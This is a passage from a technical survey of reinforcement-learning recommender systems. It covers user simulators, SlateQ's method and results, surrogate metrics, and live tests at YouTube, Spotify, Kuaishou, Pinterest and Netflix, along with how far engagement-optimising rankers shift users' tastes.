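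*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) uses such simulated users to study whether recommendations narrow people's interests over repeated rounds. Each simulated user has two profiles. The base profile, drawn from a real person's history, anchors the user's tastes, while the second changes during the simulation. Each user also has a short-term memory of recent rounds and a long-term record of all rounds. From time to time, the language model condenses this record into an updated profile.

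The reflection step serves the same purpose as RecSim's transition model but has no formula to inspect. Researchers can calculate from RecSim's formula that its users' dislikes strengthen faster than their likes. To find a similar bias in a language model, they have to run many simulated users and compare the results. The model may also change a profile partly because the simulator prompts it to reflect on what has changed.

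Several recent studies have tested whether language-model users respond as people do:

- *Mirroring Users* (2025) finds that these simulators lean too heavily on what the language model learned in its general training. Further training on real feedback from recommender systems brought their choices significantly closer to those of real users.
- *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) places simulated users in a daily-life context and tests whether they recover people's past preferences for films, books and games. It also compares their behaviour with the results of real A/B tests of food recommendations, and reports a closer match to human preferences than without the context. A cheaper version that summarises the context can miss short-term effects such as late-night tiredness.
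- *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) tests whether simulated users follow their own specifications. A trait for how active a user is should affect only how long she browses. In practice it also changed what she appeared to like, and this distorted the satisfaction scores that researchers use to compare recommenders.

The A/B comparison is the most valuable of these because it checks simulated users against what people did under different recommenders, but it still compares only responses. *SR-Agent* (2026) also cites an evaluation in which users simulated by language models differed systematically from people in tasks such as choosing items and giving feedback.

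None of these tests shows that users simulated by language models change as people do. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign real people to one of two rankers for several months and measure their tastes before and after. They would then give simulated copies of the same people the same recommendations and compare the shifts. A simulator could pass every test of choices and ratings but still fail this one, for example by making simulated users too easy to persuade. Stronger language models will probably give more lifelike answers, but the comparison with people would still be necessary.

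*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* says further work is especially important where a simulator helps train recommenders that influence users over time. A ranker trained this way will learn to exploit whatever influences the simulated users, including quirks that real people don't share.

### A user with habits and plans

The simulators so far mostly change what users like. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, model people who keep using a feed against their own long-term interest. Their simulated user learns in two ways at once. The habitual part values an action by how rewarding it has been in the past, while the goal-directed part plans ahead using a model of the consequences. A parameter β sets the balance:

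value = β × planned value + (1 − β) × habitual value

Suppose that opening the app has a habitual value of 5 and a planned value of −2, because the user expects it to take up her evening, and that going for a walk is worth 1 by both measures. For a user with β = 0.2, opening the app is worth 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 5 = 3.6, so she opens it. For a user with β = 0.8, it is worth −0.6, so she goes for the walk. The choice switches at a β of about 0.57. The two users know the same things about the app and differ only in how much weight they give to the planned value.

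Livella and colleagues simulated a feed where a short visit can turn into a long one, with a 50% chance in the paper's example, and long visits lead to harmful after-effects. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. When the recommender only maximised engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly ended up over-using the feed, while users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left it.

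The researchers then added a second module, which was rewarded when users avoided content and penalized when they stayed too long. This reduced overuse, but many users eventually stopped using the feed. When both modules learned from every interaction, more users alternated between the feed and healthier activities.

The two-part model of habit and planning comes from computational neuroscience, so it has some grounding in research on people. But Livella and colleagues used only synthetic data, and they chose how addictive each population found the content. They call a user "addicted" if she chooses short-term rewards too often in the simulation, and they say this isn't a clinical diagnosis. Their result is a good reason to try a paired design on a real feed, but it doesn't show how many real users are in the addictive group or whether a company would accept the loss of viewing time.

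### What a simulation can establish

A simulation can prove that something is possible under stated assumptions. In the Choc-Kale model, for example, a ranker can predict every response perfectly and still reduce engagement. Simulations can also rule out methods with little effort, because a ranking method that fails when users follow simple, known rules is unlikely to do better with real people, whose rules are unknown.

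Ie and colleagues, who developed RecSim, see it as a controlled setting for studying particular aspects of behaviour, and as a way for companies to share what they know about users without sharing the users' data. They say they don't aim for a "perfect" simulator or expect anyone to deploy the rankers trained in it, though they say in Google's announcement of RecSim that what works in simulation may in some cases carry over to live systems.

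Results are more convincing when they hold under different assumptions. SlateQ's results held when the choice model changed. A similar test for the transition model would run the same ranker on users whose dislikes grow stronger, users who come to like whatever they click and users who respond to quality. If the ranker helped all three groups, its success would depend much less on which account of human taste is right.

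Simulations can't show how large an effect is in the real world. In the SlateQ experiments, one video moves a neutral user's interest by 0.3, which is 15% of the scale from −1 to 1. The researchers chose that number to make a stylised model work and don't present it as a measurement. With a step parameter of 0.003, the same user would move by 0.003, and a shift that took ten videos in the original might take a thousand or more. Both simulations would show a ranker changing people's tastes, but a real viewer might notice the change within an afternoon at the first rate and only after months at the second.

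## How a ranker learns to lead users toward better content

In the SlateQ experiments, Ie and colleagues reward the ranker only for engagement, yet simulated users end up watching better videos. The ranker learns to recommend these videos because the researchers designed the users to stay longer when the videos are good.

### Why quality pays in the simulator

Each simulated user starts a session with 200 units of time. Watching an item uses 4 units, and looking at a slate without picking anything uses 0.5. A satisfying item gives some of the time back as a bonus:

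bonus = (0.9 / 3.4) × 4 × satisfaction

In these experiments, Ie and colleagues set a user's satisfaction equal to the item's quality, although it could also depend on her interest in the topic. Her interests therefore affect what she picks but not how satisfied she is afterwards. The average quality of a topic lies between −3 and 3.

An item of quality 0 uses the full 4 units of the user's time. An item of quality 3 earns a bonus of about 3.2 units, so it uses only 0.8. At quality −3 the bonus becomes a penalty, and the item uses about 7.2. A user could watch about 240 items before her time ran out if she saw only the best ones, compared with 50 if they were all average or 28 if they were all the worst.

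The reported results are consistent with a reward of 4 for every item watched, whatever its quality. A myopic ranker therefore selects videos that the user is likely to pick, whether they are good or bad.

A long-horizon ranker also counts the viewing that the remaining time will bring. With random slates, users turned their 200 units into about 159 units of viewing, or roughly 0.8 per unit of time. At that rate, a user with 100 units left has the following long-term values:

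| What she does next | Viewing now | Time left | Later viewing | Long-term value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches an item of quality 3 | 4 | 99.2 | 79.3 | 83.3 |
| Watches an item of quality 0 | 4 | 96.0 | 76.8 | 80.8 |
| Watches an item of quality −3 | 4 | 92.8 | 74.3 | 78.3 |
| Picks nothing | 0 | 99.5 | 79.6 | 79.6 |

The worst item is worth less than no click, because it uses up time the user would have spent on other videos. The break-even quality is about −1.4. For items below that, a ranker built to maximize viewing should do better if the user picks nothing.

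The ranker's behavior depends on the time bonus. If Ie and colleagues had given the bonus to poor items instead, the same ranker would have learned to look for poor items. *Time-Constrained Recommendations* (Chakrabarty and Pal, 2025) trains rankers on simulated shoppers who also have limited time but don't gain more when satisfied. In its preliminary results, a longer horizon fitted more products into that time, and it clearly raised clicks only for shoppers with small or medium time budgets. Looking further ahead led the rankers to use shoppers' time more efficiently, but gave them no incentive to find better products.

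Researchers still write the link between responses and session length into their simulators by hand. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026), for example, changes KuaiSim's rule for when users leave so that session length depends on how they respond to the recommendations. Designers can also put quality directly in the reward. *FEBR* (2021) does this with simulated users in RecSim, basing the reward on watch time and on a video's quality, measured by its accuracy, teaching value, importance and entertainment. The ranker is then rewarded for showing good videos even if they don't prolong the session, but somebody has to judge the videos first.

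### Why slates make learning hard

The table gives values for single items, but the ranker has to choose a slate of several. Ignoring order, there are 120 possible slates of three items from ten candidates, and about 2.6 × 10²³ slates of ten items from a thousand candidates.

A ranker that treated every slate as a separate action could try only a tiny fraction of them and would learn very little from each attempt. If a viewer enjoyed a pottery video shown beside two news clips, the ranker would not apply that result to a slate that showed the same video beside two recipes, where it might also do well. Even if the value of every slate were known, the ranker would still have to find the best one while the viewer waited for the page to load. Ie and colleagues say that commercial systems often allow tens of milliseconds for this.

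### From slates to items

SlateQ avoids these problems by learning a value for each item and calculating the value of a slate from those. This requires two assumptions:

- **Single choice.** The user consumes one item from the slate, or nothing.
- **Only the choice matters.** The reward and the change in the user depend on the item she consumes, and the other items on the slate have no effect on either.

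Let P(i | s, A) be the probability that a user in state s picks item i from slate A, with "nothing" counted as one of the items. Under the two assumptions, the expected reward of the slate is an average over what she might pick, and so is the probability of each next state:

R(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) · R(s, i)

P(s′ | s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) · P(s′ | s, i)

Putting both into the earlier formula for long-term value and collecting the terms for each item gives

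Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) · Q̄(s, i)

where

Q̄(s, i) = R(s, i) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, i) · V(s′)

Q̄(s, i) is the long-term value of item i in state s if the user picks it. A slate's value is the sum of its items' long-term values, each multiplied by the chance that the user picks that item. The ranker now needs only one value per item in each state, and what it learns about an item applies to every slate containing that item.

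Take the slate from the choice-model example, with a gardening, a history and a football video for a user whose interests in them are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.5. Suppose their qualities are −3, 3 and 0. Using the long-term values in the table above, the slate is worth

0.39 × 78.3 + 0.26 × 83.3 + 0.13 × 80.8 + 0.22 × 79.6 ≈ 80.2

If a second history video of quality 3 replaces the gardening video, the chance that the user picks something falls from 78% to 75%, but the value of the slate rises to about 82.0. A myopic ranker compares only the expected viewing now, which is 3.14 units with the gardening video and 3.01 with the history video, so it keeps the gardening video. SlateQ makes the switch, and the user becomes more likely to watch a good video.

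The single-choice assumption suits a home page where people open one video at a time. When a viewer comes back for another, the ranker can treat that as a new choice by a user in a new state. The assumption suits an online shop less well, since customers may put several things in the basket before looking closely at any of them.

The second assumption is more doubtful for preferences. Ie and colleagues acknowledge that thumbnails and descriptions may arouse curiosity even if the user doesn't click, but they consider the assumption a reasonable simplification where such effects are small. A viewer who scrolls past forty headlines about crime may become more worried about crime without opening any of them, and SlateQ would attribute none of that change to the headlines.

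### Learning the values from experience

The ranker starts with rough estimates of Q̄ and corrects them as it observes users. Suppose a user in state s picks item i and produces reward r, which leaves her in state s′, where the ranker shows a new slate A′. The update is

Q̄(s, i) ← α · [r + γ · Σ P(j | s′, A′) · Q̄(s′, j)] + (1 − α) · Q̄(s, i)

The part in square brackets is a new estimate of the item's value, which adds the reward received to the estimated value of the next slate. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. If the old estimate is 80, the reward is 4, the next slate is worth 78 and nothing is discounted, the new estimate is 82. With a learning rate of 0.1, the ranker's estimate moves from 80 to 80.2.

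After enough updates, the ranker's estimates for earlier choices reflect later rewards. The ranker learns the bonus without a formula, from data in which sessions tend to continue after some items and end sooner after others. Ie and colleagues sketch a proof that the estimates converge to the correct values under standard conditions, which include trying every item often enough.

The update has two versions, which differ in the slate A′. On-policy learning, which the paper calls SARSA, uses the slate that the current ranker showed, so it estimates an item's value if the ranker keeps choosing slates as it does now. Q-learning uses the slate with the highest estimated value, whether or not users saw it, so it estimates the item's value if the ranker chooses the best slates it can from then on.

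The difference between on-policy learning and Q-learning can matter for preference shifts. Suppose a video would interest a viewer in a topic with many good videos, but the current ranker rarely shows that topic. On-policy learning will give the video a low value at first, because the ranker would seldom follow it with more videos on the topic. Q-learning can value it highly straight away. On-policy learning can catch up in stages if the company repeatedly ranks by the new values, collects fresh logs and retrains. This fits the way platforms already retrain their models, and it avoids a search for the best slate at every training step.

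Once the ranker has a value for each item, it has to build a slate. A simple method multiplies each item's value by its appeal, meaning its weight in the choice model, and takes the items with the highest products. This can go wrong because items compete for the same click, so a popular item can draw clicks away from more valuable ones. In an example from the paper, item a has an appeal of 2 and a value of 0.8, while two other items each have an appeal of 1 and a value of 1. Picking nothing has an appeal of 1 and a value of 0. The simple method puts item a on the slate first, because its product is 1.6 and the others' are 1. But a slate of item a and one of the others is worth 2.6/4 = 0.65, while a slate of the two others is worth 2/3, or about 0.67.

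A greedy method recalculates the scores after adding each item. This often helps, but the method still fails in this example. Ie and colleagues also show how to find the exact best slate with linear programming, a standard optimisation technique that takes longer to run.

### What the rankers learned

In the environment where 6 of the 20 topics are high-quality, Ie and colleagues trained each ranker for 300,000 steps and tested it on 5,000 simulated users. "Return" is the average total reward per session.

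| Ranker | Average return | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Random slates | 159.2 | −0.59 |
| Myopic | 166.3 | −0.54 |
| SlateQ, on-policy, simple slate method | 168.4 | −0.49 |
| SlateQ, on-policy, greedy slate method | 172.1 | −0.39 |
| SlateQ, Q-learning, exact best slate | 174.6 | −0.31 |

Every long-horizon ranker beat the myopic one on both measures, and the best version increased engagement by about 5% over it. Ie and colleagues emphasise a larger figure, that one version of SlateQ provides a "105.6% greater improvement" than myopic ranking. This percentage compares gains over random slates, which were 14.6 units for that version and 7.1 for the myopic ranker. That version's total engagement was 4.5% higher than the myopic ranker's.

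The bonus formula accounts for most of the best ranker's gain. An item takes about 4.57 units of time at the myopic ranker's average quality and 4.32 at the best ranker's. This difference would let a user watch nearly 6% more items, close to the 5% the researchers measured.

Average quality stayed below zero even for the best ranker, partly because most of the catalogue is poor. The average across the 20 topics is −0.6, almost exactly what random slates delivered. But three of the ten candidates typically come from the high-quality topics, and a ranker that always showed the three from the best topics would reach an average quality of about 1.2. If users picked from such slates as often as from random ones, the same time calculation would give a return of around 250.

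This is a rough calculation from the published settings, but the gap between 250 and 174.6 is very large. Either the trained rankers missed most of the available engagement, or the experiment differed from its description in a way that made good items harder to use. If the rankers missed that engagement, the negative average would reflect weak learning, since better videos would also have brought more engagement in this simulator.

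A comparison with a ranker that learned a separate value for every slate shows what happens when the two goals come apart. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *SLATEQ*, the conference version of the paper, report click rates for this test as well:

| Ranker | Average return | Average quality | Slates with a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slates | 160.6 | −0.61 | 58% |
| Whole-slate learning | 164.2 | −0.51 | 57% |
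| SlateQ, on-policy | 170.7 | −0.53 | 71% |

Whole-slate learning found slightly better videos than SlateQ but produced less engagement, because users picked something from fewer slates. It also took about six times as long to train. Ie and colleagues count SlateQ as the clear winner, and by their measure it is, but a designer who cared most about quality could have preferred whole-slate learning.

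SlateQ could have raised quality by changing users' interests or by showing better videos on topics they already liked, and the results don't show which. Ie and colleagues write in their simulator paper that users' interests move to higher-quality topics if the ranker learns which topics have more long-term value. The interest-update rule makes this possible, but none of the published tables reports how far interests moved. Running the same rankers on users with fixed interests would have helped to tell these explanations apart. If quality had risen by as much, the preference shifts would have contributed nothing.

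### When users choose differently

SlateQ needs a choice model, both to estimate the value of the next slate and to build the slate it shows. The test on cascade users, described earlier, gives some idea of how much worse SlateQ performs when that model is wrong.

When the choice model contained errors, the best version of SlateQ scored 167.6 on engagement, compared with 163.6 for myopic ranking and 159.9 for random slates. Its lead over myopic ranking was about 2.4%, half of what it had been with the correct model. Average quality was also higher, at −0.39 compared with −0.51 for myopic ranking.

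Ie and colleagues also suggest that on-policy learning may be more robust to such errors. Q-learning uses the choice model to search for the best slate during training, so it can pick slates that look best only because the model is wrong. The reasoning is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With the simple slate method, on-policy learning earned 166.8 and Q-learning 166.5. They describe this as a reversal of the earlier order, though both had earned 168.4 in the earlier test.

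### When the horizon is too short

The simulated sessions always end, so Ie and colleagues could use a discount factor of 1 and count later viewing in full. Petru-Luca Pantea used 0.5 in his bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Adapting to Dynamic User Preferences in Recommendation Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). He tested SlateQ on modified RecSim users with 500 units of time and slates of two. Quality in his version runs from 0 to 1.

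| Users' tastes | SlateQ's engagement, compared with random slates | Average quality with SlateQ | Average quality with random slates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | +9.2% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Changing slowly | +10.4% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Changing fast | +14.2% | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Engagement rose substantially, but quality hardly changed. Pantea concludes that with a moderate discount factor the ranker is myopic and matches videos to users' current interests instead of guiding them to better ones.

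Such a ranker is especially likely to miss a time bonus. In the Choc-Kale model, showing Kale improves the next response. Here, a good video makes the session end later, and the extra viewing may come a hundred slates after the video that caused it. At a discount factor of 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of its value.

The discount factor may not be the whole explanation. Pantea's videos give back at most a fifth of the time spent on them, whereas the best ones in the original simulator give back about four-fifths. He also draws each video's quality independently of its topic, so there are no high-quality topics for a ranker to lead people to. He gives a further reason for the flat quality figures, which is that engagement with a video depends on how well it matches the user's interests. With all of these changes, a ranker gains less from recommending high-quality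 videos. The thesis shows that SlateQ can raise engagement without raising quality much, but it doesn't compare different discount factors in the same environment, so it can't show how much of that result came from the short horizon.

SlateQ's advantage in engagement grew as users' tastes became easier to change, while the quality of what they watched stayed about the same. Pantea credits the way SlateQ splits slates into items. The ranker may also have benefited from tastes moving towards what it was already showing, though he doesn't test this.

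### Three weeks on YouTube

Ie and colleagues also tested SlateQ on YouTube's home page, when the site had on the order of a billion users and a hundred million videos. The existing ranker scored videos by combining several predictions, including one of immediate engagement. The researchers replaced that prediction with an estimate of long-term engagement and kept the others. The new model used the same information about users and videos as the old one, so any difference in results probably came from the switch to long-term engagement.

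They chose the simplest version, on-policy learning with the simple slate method. It learned from pairs of consecutive visits to the home page, which might be ten minutes or ten days apart, so the researchers discounted by time instead of by step. A reward at a visit t days later is multiplied by

γ^(t / c)

where c sets the time scale. If γ were 0.9 and c were one day, engagement on a visit twelve hours later would count for 95% and engagement a week later for 48%. The paper doesn't give the values that YouTube used, or the number of days after which the model stopped counting.

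For three weeks, a small share of users received recommendations from the new ranker, while a control group had the existing one. Engagement time was higher with the new ranker throughout, and the differences were statistically significant. The conference paper plots the daily gains on a scale from 0.2% to 1.2%. In the simulator, the same version had beaten myopic ranking by 1.3%, but the two settings differ so much that the similarity is probably a coincidence. A gain this size is small for any one viewer but would be valuable to a platform as large as YouTube, especially over a ranker its engineers had already heavily optimised.

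The test showed that the method works at this scale and can increase engagement among real people. It measured how long people watched, but not video quality, satisfaction or changes in taste, so it can't confirm that the simulator's link between quality and longer sessions holds on YouTube.

Several different changes could have produced the extra viewing. The ranker may have found videos that people were glad to have seen, which brought them back for more. It may have favoured the first episode of a long series, which leads to later viewing without changing anyone's tastes. Or it may have favoured videos that left people restless and likely to open another. The model would give all three a high long-term value if they led to the same amount of watching.

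The researchers could have asked people in both groups how they felt about their time on the site, which would have helped to separate these explanations. To find out whether tastes had changed, they could have given both groups the same recommendations after the three weeks and compared what each group picked.

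## Why slow changes are hard to learn and what platforms optimise instead

To lead users towards better content, a ranker has to learn which of its choices have that effect. This was fairly easy in the SlateQ simulations, because the ranker had access to users' interests and one video could shift them a long way. On a real platform, interests and satisfaction can only be inferred from noisy responses, and one video barely changes them. The effects also build up slowly. According to Mladenov and colleagues, a recommender's influence on a user's latent state can extend over 10,000 to 100,000 events. For someone who watches a hundred clips a day, that is between three months and nearly three years.

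### Why a small advantage gets lost

In a given user state, the advantage of the best action is its long-term value minus that of the second-best action, assuming the ranker chooses as well as it can afterwards. When the advantage is small, the ranker has to estimate both values very precisely to pick the better action.

In the Choc-Kale model, with a new user and a discount factor of 0.9, starting with Choc is worth about 20.7 minutes of viewing in total, and starting with Kale is worth about 0.9 minutes more. As before, this assumes for simplicity that the ranker shows Choc at every later step. If the ranker overestimates Choc's value by 3% and underestimates Kale's by 3%, it shows Choc. In general, if each estimate can be off by as much as δ, the ranker can choose wrongly whenever the better option's advantage is less than 2δ.

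Much of the error comes from misjudging the user's state. A new user's satisfaction differs by only 0.12 depending on whether she is shown Kale or Choc once. Mladenov and colleagues gave the ranker satisfaction readings whose random errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, more than twice that difference.

Collecting more data doesn't fully solve this. The ranker learns the benefit of Kale because users with higher satisfaction readings go on to watch more. If half of the variation in the readings is noise, a higher reading predicts at most half the extra viewing that a real rise in satisfaction would bring. The ranker therefore attributes to Kale less than 2 of the 3.9 minutes of later viewing it actually produces. It still counts the immediate loss of 3 minutes in full, so it ranks Choc higher. When Mladenov and colleagues trained ten rankers on the noisy readings, the estimated values of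 Choc and Kale were practically indistinguishable except at the highest levels of satisfaction.

A longer horizon can make the errors worse. Mladenov and colleagues derive a worst-case limit on δ,

δ ≤ ε · r / (1 − γ)²

where r is the largest possible reward and ε measures how badly the ranker's summary of the user predicts her next state. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this limit a hundred times larger. The high discount factor that slow changes call for therefore also magnifies the ranker's mistakes about the user.

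### Holding an action, or charging for a switch

Mladenov and colleagues propose making the ranker repeat an action for several steps, so that its effects add up before the ranker evaluates them. After five Kales in a row, a new user's satisfaction is 0.74, and after five Chocs it is 0.26. This gap is four times the gap after one item and larger than the typical error in the readings. Under the same simplification as before, the advantage of five Kales over five Chocs is about 1.9 minutes, double the figure for a single item.

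Holding an action can lose value, because the best action may change before the run ends. The loss is small if users change slowly. If an action's long-term value can change by at most L in one step, holding actions for k steps loses at most 2kL/(1 − γ) compared with the best possible ranking. Users of a real feed wouldn't want the same video repeated, so the simulator that Ie and colleagues built has a component that stores the features of a slate and tries to produce similar slates for the rest of the run.

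A switching cost is more flexible than making the ranker repeat each action for a fixed run. During training, the designers subtract a penalty, T, from the reward whenever the ranker changes its action, so it repeats an action until the accumulated benefit of changing exceeds T. If a big news story breaks, that benefit may exceed T immediately, and the ranker can then switch without having to finish a run.

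To test both ideas, Mladenov and colleagues trained rankers on Choc-Kale users while varying the noise in the satisfaction readings. Each ranker learned from 30,000 events with randomly chosen actions. They divided satisfaction into 50 bands, so each ranker had on average 300 trials of each item in each band, far more than a platform with millions of videos could collect. They trained ten rankers for each setting and ran each one 100 times for 1,000 steps.

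Ie and colleagues tried holding actions for three and five steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, this nearly doubled the return, and they report that it brought the rankers almost level with rankers that could observe satisfaction perfectly. Switching costs of 1, 2 and 3, which they tested at a discount factor of 0.95, brought smaller gains.

Part of the gain from holding actions may come from better training data, as Mladenov and colleagues suggest. If a ranker picks each item at random, Kales and Chocs largely cancel out, and satisfaction mostly stays between about 0.36 and 0.64. If it holds each random choice for five steps, satisfaction typically reaches 0.22 or 0.78 by the end of a run, so the training data includes more users with low or high satisfaction. Training the switching-cost rankers on data from held actions would have shown how much this mattered.

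### Nudging towards a target

In a second experiment, the ranker sets a target instead of choosing an item. Items lie on the scale from pure chocolate (0) to pure kale (1). At each step, the simulator draws seven items with scores near that of the item the user last consumed. The ranker picks a target score θ of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and presents the seven items in a way that nudges the user towards it. The probability that she picks item i, with score v, is proportional to

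e^(−|v − θ| / 0.2)

If two of the items have scores of 0.4 and 0.6 and the target is 1, the user is 2.7 times as likely to pick the second as the first. If she picks the second, the next seven items will centre on 0.6, so a series of small nudges can move her far from where she started. Holding the target for three or five steps improved the results about as much as in the two-item experiment.

The choice formula contains the target but not the user's own tastes, so the experiment assumes that nudges work and tests only whether a ranker can learn where to aim them. The reward is again engagement, so the ranker would nudge users toward chocolate if that increased engagement in the long run.

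### Predicting a later outcome from an early sign

Platforms have mostly relied instead on something they can measure within days that predicts the outcome they care about. Statisticians call this a surrogate. In medicine, a trial may use blood pressure as a surrogate for heart attacks, which take years to occur.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a day of discussion among 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Their standard problem is to use seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users six months later. The participants agreed that platforms prioritise long-term business outcomes. In this literature, "long-term" therefore usually refers to how long people keep using the service, not whether it is good for them.

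The simplest surrogate is the early effect on the outcome itself, such as using the effect on viewing after two weeks to predict the effect after two months. The participants said that more elaborate surrogates often do no better. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. This suggests that, unlike in Choc and Kale, the early effects of most routine changes to a service are a good guide to their later effects.

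Changes to content quality are one of the exceptions. When YouTube reduced the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months. A team relying on a two-week surrogate would have rejected the change. Early signs are least reliable for the kind of recommendation that motivates long-horizon ranking.

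Surrogates can also fail because of how a company finds them. People with a lot of free time watch more this week and are also more likely to be around in six months, so the two are correlated even if watching more doesn't make anyone stay. Sigerson and colleagues therefore prefer surrogates learned from past experiments, though few platforms have run enough long ones. Even a good surrogate can stop working once a team tries to raise it. One participant described a company that finds activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and so sends everybody a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts much about activity on day 60.

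### Spotify's podcasts

Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, addressed the small-advantage problem at Spotify. So many things affect a person's total listening over sixty days that the effect of one podcast recommendation is almost impossible to detect. They looked instead at the listener's relationship with a particular show, which a single recommendation can change a great deal by leading the listener to play it for the first time.

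For a show that is new to the listener, the score is

chance that she plays it × (1 + expected number of later days on which she returns to it)

The team calls the two parts "clickiness" and "stickiness". To estimate a show's stickiness, they took listeners who had discovered it anywhere in the app more than 60 days earlier, and counted how many of the 59 days after discovery each one returned to it. Suppose a celebrity interview show has a 10% chance of a first play and its listeners return on two more days, while a history show has a 6% chance and its listeners return on nine more days. A myopic ranker, based only on the chance of a first play, recommends the interview show. The new score multiplies that chance by the total number of listening days, including the first, so the history show ranks higher, with 0.06 × 10 = 0.6 against 0.10 × 3 = 0.3.

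The first live test used a banner on the app's home screen in twelve markets. Each user received one recommendation from a list of between 3 and 74 shows picked by editors, and the researchers followed the users for sixty days. For 63% of users, the choice of show depended on the ranking method. Among these users, fewer people played the show recommended by the long-term method, but average listening to the recommended show was 81% higher than under the myopic method, and users spent 32% more days with it. The median also rose by more than 80%, so a few heavy listeners didn't account for the result.

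These figures count only time spent with the recommended show, which could have replaced other listening. A nine-week test on a shelf called "Shows you might like" measured listening to all podcasts, which was 1.7% higher in the eighth week. In the same test, 5.4% more users made a lasting discovery, defined as a show they played on at least three days and for at least two hours. The gain in listening took many weeks to appear in full, so a short test would have understated it.

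For shows a listener already knows, Maystre and colleagues count only the difference the recommendation makes. Someone who plays the same news show every morning would play it anyway, so putting it on the banner earns almost no credit. Without this rule, a ranker could look very successful by recommending shows people already play regularly.

The Spotify study is good evidence that looking weeks ahead changes which items a recommender should show, and that real people respond roughly as predicted. It doesn't show that the listeners were better off. Returning to a podcast over two months is better evidence of its worth than one click, but it still measures continued use. The method also treats the listener's general tastes as given, so it wouldn't detect a show that gradually changed what else she wanted to hear.

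### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

REINFORCE is a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts the probability of each action directly, without first estimating its long-term value. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes its use at YouTube in one of the many retrieval models that propose videos to the ranking stage. If a user clicks a recommended video, training raises the probability of recommending that video to similar users, in proportion to the reward over the next 4 to 10 hours.

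Most of the work went into correcting for logs that older recommenders had produced. A video that those recommenders showed constantly appears often in the data, so without a correction the new model would learn to show it constantly too. Chen and colleagues weight each logged choice by the new model's probability of making it divided by the old system's, a method called importance weighting. A video with a 5% chance of being shown under the new model and 1% under the old system counts five times. The weight is capped at about 20.

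They add a second correction because YouTube shows many videos at once. It multiplies the update by

K · (1 − π)^(K−1)

where π is the video's current probability and K is 16 in the live system. The multiplier is close to 16 for a video that the model almost never proposes and about 0.08 for one with a 30% chance. Training therefore stops promoting a clear favourite and raises other good candidates.

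The team tested the changes one after another, each against the system of the time:

| Change | Time spent watching | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on some randomised recommendations | +0.07% | not reported |
| Correcting for the old system's choices | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Correcting for showing many videos at once | +0.85% | −0.16% |

Correcting for the old system's choices also nearly tripled the share of proposals from outside the most frequently proposed videos. Chen and colleagues take the 0.53% rise in videos viewed as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more, but neither that number nor watch time measures enjoyment. They counted the next change as an improvement because watch time rose, even though users viewed fewer videos.

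Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, also points out that Chen and colleagues never isolated the effect of counting later rewards in their tests. The old and new models in each test used the same reward, so the gains came from the corrections. And a horizon of a few hours is too short to include a change in taste that takes months.

### Training for return visits

More recent systems often count return visits as well as time spent. The argument is that an app can keep someone watching by playing the next video automatically, but the person has to decide to open it again the next day. People can also open an app out of habit, though, or because all their friends are on it.

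Kuaishou has published results from several live tests. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a ranker that learns the value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator over time. Its developers first used it to raise revenue from live streams, then tested it on the short-video feed with 20% of users in November and December 2024. Watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The developers call a 0.02% gain in retention highly significant and equate it with "millions of additional active users". But Kuaishou has a little over 400 million daily users, and 0.02% of that is about 80,000 people, a very small gain, though still worth having for the company.

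*SWIM* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate slates, raised time in the Kuaishou app by 0.351% and seven-day retention by 0.048% in a week-long test. Users spend more than two hours a day in the app on average, so the increase in time is about 25 seconds a day. The retention result is hard to interpret after only a week. Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily use takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect closes the same fraction of the remaining gap each day, a seven-day test captures around 15% of it.

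Pinterest, where people save images and ideas for later, used a more specific signal. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes training a recommender to predict whether users will return to what they have saved. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, the number of people who clicked on saved content again within seven days rose by 1.42%. This still measures use, but of something the person chose to keep, so it is more convincing than time spent in a feed.

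Netflix's goal sounds closer to welfare. It built *GenRec* (2026), a ranker based on a large language model, to maximise members' "long-term satisfaction". Its engineers worry that a model trained on immediate responses would favour binge-watching over discovery. They therefore use separate models to estimate how strongly each kind of early engagement correlates with long-term outcomes, and give the more promising kinds more weight in training. The estimates come from historical data, so the free-time problem described above may affect them. Netflix also infers satisfaction from what members do, without asking them.

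None of these systems needs to follow a user through tens of thousands of events. Designers have put most of the long-term reasoning into the reward and kept the training simple. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) gives the practical reason that REINFORCE-style training is often difficult to run across the different parts of a service. It instead combines several later signals, on the grounds that no single one fully captures long-term value to the user.

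### Asking the viewer

Surveys come closer to measuring welfare because users answer for themselves. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes questionnaire answers as a more accurate but sparse signal, so a platform has to train a model to predict how users who didn't respond would have answered.

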